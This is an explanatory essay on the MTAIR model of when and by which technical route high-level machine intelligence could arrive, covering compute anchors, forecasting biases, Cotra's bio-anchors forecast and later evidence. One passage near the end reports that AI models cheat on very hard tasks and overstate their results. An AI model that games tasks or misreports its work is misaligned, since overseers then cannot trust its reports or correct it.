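# Paths to High-Level Machine Intelligence: the MTAIR model of how and when advanced AI could arrive

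## The post and the model it belongs to

Daniel Eth's *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence* (2021) is a long post about when, and by which technical route, machines might become able to do almost all the information-processing work that people do. Well-informed people disagree widely on both questions, and Eth, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote the post largely to show why. It breaks the problem into cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's conclusion, and traces how they affect one another.

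Eth announced the post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 September 2021. It is the third of eight posts in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, a sequence David Manheim (2021) put together for the project of the same name. The sequence page credits the post to Eth alone, though Eth lists eight collaborators, including Manheim.

MTAIR grew out of a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It mapped the hypotheses central to debates about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The MTAIR team wanted to add hypotheses and newer research to the map, then turn it into a model that could be used for calculations. Users would enter their own or an expert's probabilities, and the software would calculate the resulting chance of a catastrophe. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year, and part of the team then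 continued with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Eth's post covers an early part of the model, which estimates when high-level machine intelligence could arrive and what kind it would be.

### What counts as high-level machine intelligence

Eth wants to estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. HLMI means machines that, individually or together, can do almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do, or can quickly learn to. A large collection of narrow specialists could count as HLMI even if none of them could do a whole job. So could a system that doesn't know a job at first but learns it quickly, as a new employee does. Excelling at examinations isn't enough, because the tasks include those of managers, scientists and startup founders. HLMI would also have to cope with other people and with unpredictable situations.

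Eth avoids more common terms because many readers think they imply assumptions that not everyone accepts. "Artificial general intelligence" implies that general intelligence is a coherent idea, which the AI researcher François Chollet disputes and which is an open question in the model. Forecasters often define "transformative AI" by its effect on the world, so predicting when it will arrive partly means guessing how economies will respond. Notes from a workshop on a later MTAIR model, posted under *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, support this concern. They report that it is hard to convert a probability for one such term into a probability for another, because each definition includes assumptions that have little to do with progress in AI. The definition of HLMI is also imprecise, because Eth never specifies what share of tasks counts as "almost all".

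### How to read the model

The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for decision models. On screen it looks like boxes joined by arrows. Each node represents a hypothesis, such as whether companies will race to HLMI, or a quantity, such as how fast world GDP grows. A module is a group of linked nodes. Small squares mark where conditions combine by AND, OR or NOT. Once the nodes have numbers, the program can run a Monte Carlo simulation. It repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and computes the result, producing a spread of dates instead of a single one.

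In the model, an arrow from A to B means that learning about A should change one's probability for B, whether or not A causes B. For example, some people take the small size of the human genome as a sign that the brain's design is simple, so a machine equivalent might be simple too. An arrow can therefore run from the genome to the machine, even though the genome doesn't cause the machine to exist.

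The model's arrows never form a loop, so it can't represent feedback. This is a real limitation because AI development has many feedback loops. Better AI may raise GDP, which funds more computing, which in turn improves AI. Heavier spending on chips may also make chips cheaper. Eth mentions both effects but leaves them out of the model. A user who thinks that AI short of HLMI will speed up research can raise the assumed rate of progress, but the model does not raise it again as the AI improves. This is probably the largest gap in the model's structure for anyone who expects AI to automate AI research.

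### Two judgements that recur throughout

Nearly every part of the post involves a judgement about the difficulty of marginal intelligence improvements, meaning how hard it is to make further small gains once a machine is near the human level. If these gains are easy, somewhat more computing power or a minor change of method might be enough for a system to reach that level, whereas if they are hard, each one takes prolonged work.

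Eth takes the answer from a companion module, which Issa Rice and Sammy Martin described in the preceding post. The module covers claims from human evolution, machine learning, human culture, the history of AI and the human brain, along with what each implies about machines. The evidence is hard to interpret. For instance, the intelligence of human ancestors seems to have risen unusually fast. This suggests that gains were not getting much harder to find if natural selection was favouring intelligence about as strongly as before, but they could have been getting harder and harder if selection for intelligence had suddenly become far stronger.

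To weigh such claims the team uses a naive Bayes classifier. For each claim one estimates how probable it would be in a world where improvements are easy, and how probable in a world where they are hard. The ratio of the two is the claim's weight:

odds of "easy" after the evidence = odds before × (P(claim | easy) ÷ P(claim | hard)), multiplied out over all the claims

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a uniform structure across the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) is 60% likely if improvements are easy and 40% likely if they are hard, a ratio of 1.5. Three true claims with that ratio would turn even odds that improvements are easy into about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. An irrelevant claim has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The method is appealing because it separates whether a claim is true from what it implies. A neuroscientist can judge whether the neocortex is uniform without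 judging what that means for machines, which is usually the less certain part.

The method is "naive" because it treats the claims as independent once one knows whether improvements are easy, and they may well not be. A small genome and a uniform neocortex both point to a simple brain design, so counting each in full counts some of the evidence twice. If two of the three claims above were the same evidence, the answer would be 69%. One reader objected that a node about whether "ML" shows easy improvements was unclear about which kind of machine learning counted. Someone who thinks a big insight is still missing could regard current systems as a dead end but expect easy gains once that insight is found.

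The other recurring input is the hard paths hypothesis, the claim that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence. It affects how hard it would be to find the right data or simulated world for training.

### From computing power to a date

The calculation starts with a hardware module, which estimates the compute, or amount of calculation, that an HLMI project could afford in each year. Three forecasting methods use this estimate. The most detailed is an inside view, a forecast based on the specific steps that could lead to an outcome, and it covers seven possible routes to HLMI. The other two are outside views, which rely on base rates or trends. One compares HLMI with past developments, and the other extrapolates automation and progress in AI.

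The model then combines the three, using weights meant to reflect how well each kind of method has worked for other technologies. Users who think AI would already be causing more disruption if HLMI were close can also apply a correction that makes very early dates less likely.

Within the inside view, a route generally succeeds only when it has both the hardware and the software it needs (software here includes suitable training data). HLMI arrives as soon as any one route succeeds. In other words:

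date of a route = the later of its hardware date and its software date

date of HLMI = the earliest of all the route dates

This looks harmless, but it distorts the answer even when every single estimate is fair. Suppose two events will both truly happen in 2050, and that each estimate is independently ten years early or ten years late, with equal chance. Four outcomes are then equally likely:

| Estimate A | Estimate B | Earlier of the two | Later of the two |
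|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 2040 | 2060 | 2040 | 2060 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2040 | 2060 |
| 2060 | 2060 | 2060 | 2060 |
| **Average: 2050** | **2050** | **2045** | **2055** |

If A and B are rival routes, the model takes the earlier date, so its estimate is five years too early on average. Its estimate is five years too late when A and B are the hardware and software for a single route, because it then takes the later date. Eth points out both biases and calls the early one an optimizer's curse, but doesn't correct for either, being unsure which is larger.

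If every route in the toy example has two requirements, and every requirement is still actually met in 2050, the forecast averages 2051 with two routes, 2048 with three, and 2043 with seven. On these assumptions, the early bias outweighs the late bias once there are three or more routes.

That does not justify adding seven years to the model's output. Estimates for routes with many requirements, such as emulating a brain, lean later than the example allows for. Routes that are actually far off will seldom come first, so they add little to the early bias. The errors are also not independent, since every route uses the same forecast of available compute and most use the same judgement about marginal improvements. If all the estimates were wrong by the same amount in the same direction, taking the earliest or the latest would add no bias, and the forecast would be off by that same amount.

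### What became of the numbers

Eth's post describes the model's structure but gives no date for HLMI and no overall probability of reaching it by a given year. Its figures only illustrate how a calculation would work. When a reader suggested letting people enter their own numbers, a team member replied that the software could already do this, but that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or started formal elicitation.

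Manheim devoted the last post of the sequence to elicitation, the structured collection of experts' judgements. The team planned to hold off on asking for probabilities, because a question about the date of HLMI is of little use if respondents understand the term differently or reject it. So it turned to pile sorting, a technique from anthropology and sociology. A participant groups cards bearing terms from AI and AI safety in whatever way seems useful, and talks through the reasons. Participants can add cards, or copy a card that belongs in two piles. Comparing the piles should show where experts divide the subject differently. At the time of the post, the team had tried this only internally and had not worked out how to summarise the results other than by long qualitative discussion.

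The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed on 19 June 2022. Its abstract describes an initial software version that "can incorporate probability estimates" as inputs, but it gives no estimate of when HLMI will arrive.

A later article from the project, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, gives numbers for a related question. It implements in Analytica the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. The argument has six propositions that must all hold, and multiplying Carlsmith's own probabilities for them gives about 5%. The article also includes estimates from several reviewers. Only one of the six inputs concerns timing, namely the probability that sufficiently capable systems will be feasible to build by a chosen year (2070 by default). Eth had divided this question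 among many nodes, but here the user enters a single number. The reviewers hardly agreed on that number, and their estimates were spread almost evenly.

The article also includes an example that contrasts with the bias in Eth's dates. As the modellers made each of the six probabilities more uncertain, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely moved, because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. The fall in the median therefore didn't mean that the risk was lower. Combining uncertain dates by taking the "earliest" or "latest", however, does shift the average.

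Valentin Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (26 May 2025), starts from the labour of building such models by hand. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer roughly estimates that formalising one argument takes 200 to 400 expert-hours. Meyer's history of the project calls for some caution, because it says the team gathered probabilities through structured expert interviews, whereas Manheim's post reports only internal tests of the new methods.

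Meyer's system, AMTAIR, uses a language model to do this work in two passes. The language model first reads a text and lists which claims influence which. It then adds probabilities, using the author's figures where the text gives them and otherwise translating phrases such as "very likely" into numbers. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram of nodes and arrows with a table of conditional probabilities at each node. Meyer reports extracting Carlsmith's argument this way in minutes. In early attempts, some arrows pointed backwards and the structure changed on each run. The implementation chapter, *AMTAIR*, leaves comprehensive validation to future work.

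The numbers are inconsistent even in the main test case, Carlsmith's argument. Meyer's chapter lists one set of probabilities for it in the text and another in the footnotes. The first set multiplies to 6.4% and the second to 4.5%, yet both appear beside a total of about 5%. Meyer notes that several versions of Carlsmith's paper exist, but a model meant to make disagreements exact needs to be based on one specified version.

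Other recent work has taken up MTAIR's original aim of locating disagreements. *Why They Disagree* (2025) splits the statements of public figures into single propositions, sorts them into types such as factual claims and forecasts, and separates root disagreements from those that follow from them. In one comparison, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, and an opponent seem to differ over what an escaped AI would do. The analysis traces this to a disagreement about whether such a scenario has testable content. Two people in that position could not settle much by entering different probabilities into the same node, because one of them does not accept the node. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the technical foundations of the field, similarly says that people still contest both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values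 of the key parameters.

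## Scaling current deep learning: the compute available and the compute needed

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, has advanced AI the most so far. In Eth's model, it leads to HLMI in the first year when a project can afford the compute needed for training, provided suitable data exists by then. The model takes the affordable compute from its hardware module and estimates the required compute from a set of analogies, mostly with biology.

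### What a project can afford

The compute available in a given year is the project's budget divided by the cost of a unit of compute.

To estimate the cost, Eth starts from the current price and assumes that compute per dollar grows exponentially for as long as chipmakers can keep fitting more transistors onto flat silicon. The pace of this growth, loosely called Moore's law, and the year it ends are both uncertain inputs. The growth rate after that is also uncertain. It could be high if 3D chips, optical computing or specialised hardware provide further gains, though some forecasters expect a plateau. In each year of this second phase, there is some chance that growth stops altogether. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit, also caps growth unless engineers can get round it with reversible computing.

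In the comments under the post, one member of the team doubted that the end of Moore's law was a crux for anyone. The member asked who would predict AGI by 2035 if Moore's law continued, but also predict that Moore's law would end before 2030 and so delay AGI until 2050. A colleague agreed that few people would say this, but replied that some expect several years of strong growth followed by growth less than a fifth as fast, which has much the same effect. The arithmetic supports the colleague's point. At exactly a fifth of the old rate, five years of growth match one year at the old rate, so each year by which Moore's law ends early delays the required compute by four years. If budgets and algorithms did not change, ending in 2025 instead of 2030 would cause a delay of twenty years.

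Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would give growth of only 1.4 times a year. Most of the growth beyond that came from higher spending and longer training runs.

Eth assumes that the budget for an AI project starts at the cost of the most expensive one up to 2021 and grows at the recent steep rate for an uncertain number of years. After that it grows only as fast as world GDP, with two exceptions. If companies race to HLMI, it rises to the scale of tech firms' R&D budgets, measured as a share of world GDP. If a government runs a large project, it rises to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, as in the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Eth leaves out budget cuts, reasoning that budgets would recover before HLMI arrived.

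How these rules compare with 2026 depends on what counts as a project. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive single training run still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023. But the final run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs behind its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. At the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending.

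A company's total compute bill is larger still, because it includes serving customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That $50 billion is on the scale of a very large technology company's R&D budget, so on this measure Eth's race between companies has begun.

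Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes industry-wide AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. Clawdbytes' *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute yet* (2026), a summary of that analysis, equates this to 3% of US GDP. The industry already spends about three times Eth's figure for a government project, which is 1% of US GDP, or roughly $330 billion. No single project comes near that figure, which is several hundred times the cost of the largest run.

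If a government spent $330 billion renting chips of the kind Denain and Wu use in their estimates, at $2 an hour and a quarter of peak speed, it would get about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, some 300 times the largest known training run. But that would take about 38 million chips running for six months, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire capacity is equivalent to about 1.7 million. Nobody could rent 38 million chips at the going rate, so dividing a budget by a price works for a small buyer but not for the giant projects that Eth's last two rules describe. Shortages have mattered even at present scales, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a lack of chips as one reason for a pause in the growth of the largest pretraining runs.

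The steep trend also shows signs of running into limits. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5 times a year, half the growth rate of the largest training runs. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. A forum analysis, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, still projects a rise from about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028, or nearly fourfold a year.

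### What training would need

Eth estimates the compute needed using five anchors. Four are slightly modified from a 2020 draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. One of these four, the evolutionary anchor, is based on the computation involved in the entire evolution of intelligence and gives by far the highest estimate.

The human lifetime anchor is the simplest. It treats childhood as a training run: 86 billion neurons, times the compute per neuron, times 18 years. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report on the brain, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match it, within a range of roughly 10^13 to 10^17. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, so the central figure gives

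10^15 × 5.7 × 10^8 = 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a little over half the childhood figure. The largest training run that Epoch AI has been able to estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly 900 times the childhood figure, or nine times the figure obtained from the top of Carlsmith's range. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt (2026) guesses that Anthropic's Mythos took between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

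Eth applies a multiplier to the raw number to account for what evolution "pre-trained", because a newborn is not a blank slate. The multiplier could be based on how much more slowly machines learn than people do. Grok 4's training compute did not produce HLMI, so anyone who trusts this anchor, and thinks the data was good enough, must now set the multiplier at about 1,000 or more. The minimum is higher still, because the anchors describe the methods of 2021, and algorithms have improved since. If efficiency tripled each year, an estimate discussed below, the minimum is about 70,000.

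The human genome and neural network anchors both start from the number of adjustable parameters in the machine. The genome anchor sets this to the number of bytes in human DNA, arguably the "code" for human intelligence. The neural network anchor scales up today's networks until they use about as much compute as a brain. Empirical scaling laws then convert parameters into the number of data points needed, and

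training compute = data points × compute per second of experience × effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is how much experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change to it helped or hurt. For the genome anchor Eth suggests something like an animal generation, and for the neural network anchor anything from seconds to years. With invented values of 10^14 data points and 10^15 FLOP per second of experience, the choice looks like this:

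| Effective horizon length | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 10^29 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^32 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^33 |
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10^36 |

Both anchors also correct for engineered things being less efficient than natural ones. Cotra estimated that machines were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* objected that most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

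The MTAIR team added the fifth anchor, which extrapolates how benchmark scores rise with compute. It assumes that deep learning will overcome its known weaknesses, which in 2021 included difficulty with causal models of the world and abstract reasoning.

The weight each anchor gets depends on other cruxes. If marginal intelligence improvements are easy, the lower anchors get more weight. Evidence that the brain's design is simple favours the lifetime anchor, and the genome anchor gets more weight if the genome's small size is taken as a sign of simplicity. The weight of the benchmark anchor depends heavily on whether human-level scores on current benchmarks would amount to HLMI. Eth describes the result as a "linear combination" of the anchors but does not specify the scale, which greatly affects the result. With equal weights on 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP, averaging the raw numbers gives 5 × 10^35,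 so the low anchor has almost no effect, while averaging the exponents gives 10^30.

### Do longer tasks need longer training?

In the table above, going from a second to a year multiplies the compute requirement by 30 million. This figure assumes that the effective horizon grows in proportion to the length of the task, and that training compute grows in proportion to the horizon. Eth gives writing a book as a counterexample. Writing 1,000 pages may take 100 times as long as writing 10, but someone who can write the short book has most of the abilities needed for the long one, and would presumably not need 100 times the training. The model has a node for whether training compute grows in proportion to task length, but Eth was unsure how to do the calculation if it grows more slowly.

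The closest thing to data comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures a system's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists the record as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours early in 2026.

That is a 1,440-fold rise in four years. Over the same period, fivefold annual growth in training compute and threefold annual growth in efficiency together raise effective compute about 50,000-fold. So task length has not grown faster than effective compute, and the record is compatible with training requirements that rise in proportion to task length. But it is a poor test, because developers did not train these systems on 12-hour tasks with feedback only at the end. Language models learn mostly by predicting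 the next word or word fragment, and are corrected after each prediction. I think their ability to work for hours at all is better evidence for Eth's book argument than the slope of METR's graph.

The measurements are also imprecise at the longest time horizons. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of about 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated.

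The answer also changes with the kind of task and the standard of success, so a single effective horizon can't describe what current systems can do. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated that the best public models had a horizon of a little over an hour if they had to succeed 80% of the time. On a random sample of engineering work inside an AI company, the best internal model would match a human engineer on tasks of around five hours. On software tasks whose results are easy to check, systems could often do work that would take experts months.

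Cotra, who now works at METR, suggests in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that task length may matter less and less. She argues that nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, but teams routinely split year-long projects, few of which are a single indivisible task. If so, AI systems that reliably manage 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size by dividing them up. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. If it did work, the bottom row of the table would be largely irrelevant.

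### What went wrong with Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. In February 2026, Scott Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the report's framework had held up much better than its date. The main error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for the same result each year. Cotra had assumed progress of about 30% a year, and later data from Epoch AI suggested 200%. Over a decade, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 14, and 200% to a factor of 59,000.

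Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, which found that the compute image classifiers needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative system, because researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 classifier had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the forecast.

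A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate of effective compute matters. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between GPT-3 and the target at about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, closing it would take until 2042 at the 3.6-fold annual growth that the older forecasts expected, but only until 2032 at the 10.7-fold growth in Epoch AI's figures. Fuller models give similar dates. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's work gives 2043, and John Crox's rerun of Davidson's model with the newer data gives 2030.

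Eth's model is open to the same mistake because, by default, it also extrapolates past algorithmic progress over time. Users can tie the trend to hardware instead, or raise it if companies race or if AI speeds up research. But someone who had used the same paper to set the model's inputs in 2021 would have made much the same error.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more fundamental objection in 2021. He distrusted the biological comparisons altogether, and expected a paradigm change that a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent. He also thought timelines should be shorter than Cotra's, because if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something else first. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, though the new paradigm hasn't appeared. Eth's model can account for part of the objection, since deep learning is only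 one of its seven routes.

Another complaint is that the anchors merely make a prior opinion look rigorous. One forecaster reported changing the values in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median around 2030. A critic replied that a method that can yield either 2030 or 2050 leaves the answer to intuition, and the forecaster answered that working through the model had changed those intuitions. Both can be right, since the spreadsheet did not settle the date but showed that algorithmic progress was worth arguing about. More argument about it would have helped.

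In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. She again underestimated progress in her forecasts for 2026. In January she expected a METR time horizon of about 24 hours by December, but by early March she thought over 100 hours more likely. She gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

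### Two opposite views in one model

A user who thinks scaling will soon be enough for HLMI can put a high weight on the lifetime anchor and make suitable training data easier to find in the model by rejecting the hard paths hypothesis. The opposite view, that current methods can't scale to HLMI, has two versions. One is that the methods would work with the right data but nobody will assemble it, which the user enters as a strong "yes" to the hard paths hypothesis. The other is that the compute needed is astronomical. The user then puts most weight on the evolutionary anchor and adds a large penalty, either because evolution was extremely lucky or because machine learning gets stuck where evolution didn't, for example by learning to satisfy the measure of success instead of doing the task.

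Recent evidence fits the data version of the pessimistic view better than the compute version. Capabilities have kept rising with effective compute, which is hard to reconcile with an astronomical compute requirement. But Greenblatt finds much less progress on tasks that are conceptually tricky or hard to verify, such as original forecasting, than on tasks a computer can check. This is roughly what one would expect if good training environments were the limiting factor. He also reports that models cheat on very hard tasks and overstate their results, so getting stuck in Eth's sense is a real problem, though people and other agents can often catch it.

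The dispute may also depend on how much AI speeds up its own development. Greenblatt estimated in April 2026 that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as productive as if they worked 1.6 times faster, but that AI progress overall was only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. At 1.2 times the speed, a year's progress takes ten months. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and progress also needs compute for experiments and larger training runs.

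Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding alone vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Staff in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 reported an average speed-up of 4 times, though they may well overestimate. AI Futures Project now prefers to forecast from speed-up estimates rather than time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding.

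One of its forecasters starts from a speed-up of 2 times and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Coding is effectively automated at 20 times, when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes about 21 months. The wait would be 13 months starting from Anthropic's figure of 4 times, or 44 months starting from METR's lowest figure. The doubling time matters just as much, since a doubling time of ten months would double all these waits. The evidence for the doubling time comes largely from the same staff surveys.

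## Routes other than scaling: evolution, hybrids and the brain

Eth's model includes six routes to HLMI besides scaling up deep learning. Most reuse the same compute anchors, so they differ mainly in the software they need and in the crux that determines whether anyone can produce it.

| Route | Compute needed | Software needed | Main crux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | Evolutionary anchor | An environment that selects for general intelligence | Hard paths hypothesis |
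| Hybrid statistical-symbolic AI | Deep learning's requirement, adjusted up or down | Designed symbolic methods that work alongside learned ones | The bitter lesson |
| Cognitive-science approach | Human lifetime anchor | The main principles of human thought and learning | Whether the brain's design is simple |
| Whole brain emulation | Depends on the level of detail | A brain scan, a working model of the brain's parts, and a body | Whether those parts have many "side channels" |
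| Neuromorphic AGI | Human lifetime anchor | Low-level brain processes in a new arrangement | Whether large changes to the brain's design nearly always make it worse |
| Other methods | Not specified | Unknown | How often new methods appear and succeed |

### Evolving intelligence

The evolutionary route runs from today's evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidate solutions and keep the best, to a full simulation of animals evolving in a virtual world. Its compute requirement is

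evolutionary anchor = (brain-compute + environment compute) × luck ÷ (population speedup × generations speedup × per-capita speedup)

Brain-compute is the time from the first neurons to humans, multiplied by the average number of neurons alive and the compute per neuron. Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain is equivalent to about 10^4 FLOP per second per neuron. With an invented average of 10^21 living neurons over 600 million years, brain-compute is about 2 × 10^41 FLOP.

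Environment compute is the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Earlier estimates left it out because a human brain uses far more compute than even a detailed video game. Eth points out that this may not hold for tiny animals. At 10^4 FLOP per second per neuron, the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans* perform about 3 million FLOP per second. Simulating a patch of soil could easily take more. If most animals were like this worm, and simulating their surroundings took ten times as much compute as simulating their brains, the total would be eleven times the brain compute.

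The luck factor allows for the possibility that evolution on Earth succeeded unusually quickly. Eth defines it as roughly the number of Earth-like planets that get as far as something like a Precambrian jellyfish for each one that produces a technological species. The factor is 1 if no step along the way was improbable, or if the only improbable thing was Earth's environment, since that difficulty is counted in the search for a suitable environment.

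Engineers could also be faster than nature. They could choose the population size that needs the least compute, whereas Earth's carrying capacity determined how many animals there were. They could select more strongly for intelligence, which would take fewer generations, and with a good test of intelligence they wouldn't have to simulate each creature's whole lifetime. These reductions trade off against one another, since a smaller population would probably need more generations. Cotra left the reductions out because she used the anchor as close to an upper bound, whereas Eth wanted a best estimate.

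If each speedup were tenfold, and luck and the environment added nothing, the example would come to 2 × 10^38 FLOP, or about 400 billion times the compute used to train Grok 4. Fivefold annual growth in training compute would close that gap in about 17 years. Growth at the pace of Moore's law would take nearly 80 years.

### Is the right environment hard to find?

The evolutionary route needs an environment that rewards general intelligence, however much compute is available. According to the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare. One argument for it is that evolution may have passed through a very improbable step between the first neurons and humans. Our existence doesn't rule this out, because only a species that had passed that step could ask the question.

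Another argument is that intelligence may need a body. Its supporters think an agent learns what words refer to, and how objects behave, by acting in the world or in a realistic simulation of it. Opponents expect training on text, images and other kinds of data to be enough. Others think a body is unnecessary in principle, but that simpler environments would not be enough in practice. Language models are evidence against a body being strictly necessary, since they learned to do long software projects without one. But they learned from text written by people who had bodies, so they are weaker evidence on whether intelligence could evolve from scratch without bodies.

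Even without a rare step or a need for a body, learning might require a curriculum of tasks in a suitable order. Eth therefore treats the hypothesis as more likely when marginal improvements in intelligence are hard.

A commenter on the post suggested that evolution may have produced human-level intelligence several times. Besides intelligence, humans have long lives, long childhoods, complex societies and dexterous hands, and they live on land. An equally intelligent species without these advantages could have died out and left no artifacts. If so, intelligence is easier to evolve than the single known case suggests, and engineers could give a clumsy species better ways to handle objects.

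Eth thought this very unlikely, because the traits reinforce one another. Hands and intelligence are each more useful to an animal that has both, since it can think of tools and make them. The maximum intelligence of birds and mammals also seems to have risen gradually over the past 100 million years or more, which makes it hard to say when an earlier peak would have occurred. It would take about ten earlier species, not closely related, to cut the compute estimate tenfold, and even that is a small change to an anchor whose inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Eth did agree that engineers could avoid some of nature's obstacles, such as a climate that might have become uninhabitable.

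### Hybrids and the bitter lesson

Hybrid AI combines statistical learning with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. Eth does not know how to model the software for this route and asks readers for suggestions. For now, the model treats such software as more likely if marginal intelligence improvements are easy, and less likely the more the user believes the bitter lesson.

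That lesson comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to work as if the available compute were fixed, which makes it worthwhile to build in human knowledge. But compute keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-crafted ones.

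One commenter objected that "symbolic" doesn't have to mean hand-crafted. A program could build a graph of discrete concepts, and the probabilities linking them, from a large amount of raw data. This would be both symbolic and statistical, and fully compatible with Sutton's lesson. Eth agreed, and added that even a partly hand-crafted system could be compatible. The lesson predicts that the more scalable of two competitive methods will win as compute grows, which doesn't mean the crudest method always wins. Eth also wondered whether hand-crafting would become more valuable if compute stopped growing.

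The strongest recent candidates for hybrids pair a language model with a program that checks its work. One is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models then propose changes to the code, the system runs and scores the new programs, and the best correct ones join a pool for further changes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the language models as "mutation operators", but unlike natural mutations, their changes draw on knowledge of the subject.

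AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary search, but it is hardly an early version of Eth's evolutionary route. It evolves programs for a particular problem, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that it uses language models that are already trained and doesn't retrain them on the problem. It does provide a small example of the hard paths problem, because specifying what to select for took a lot of work even with a capable model making the mutations. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

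The other example is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes the small trusted kernel that the checking relies on and gives the example of two mathematicians who resolved a $1,000 Erdős prize problem and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. According to a timeline from Lean FRO, which develops the language, a system called AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a difficult university competition.

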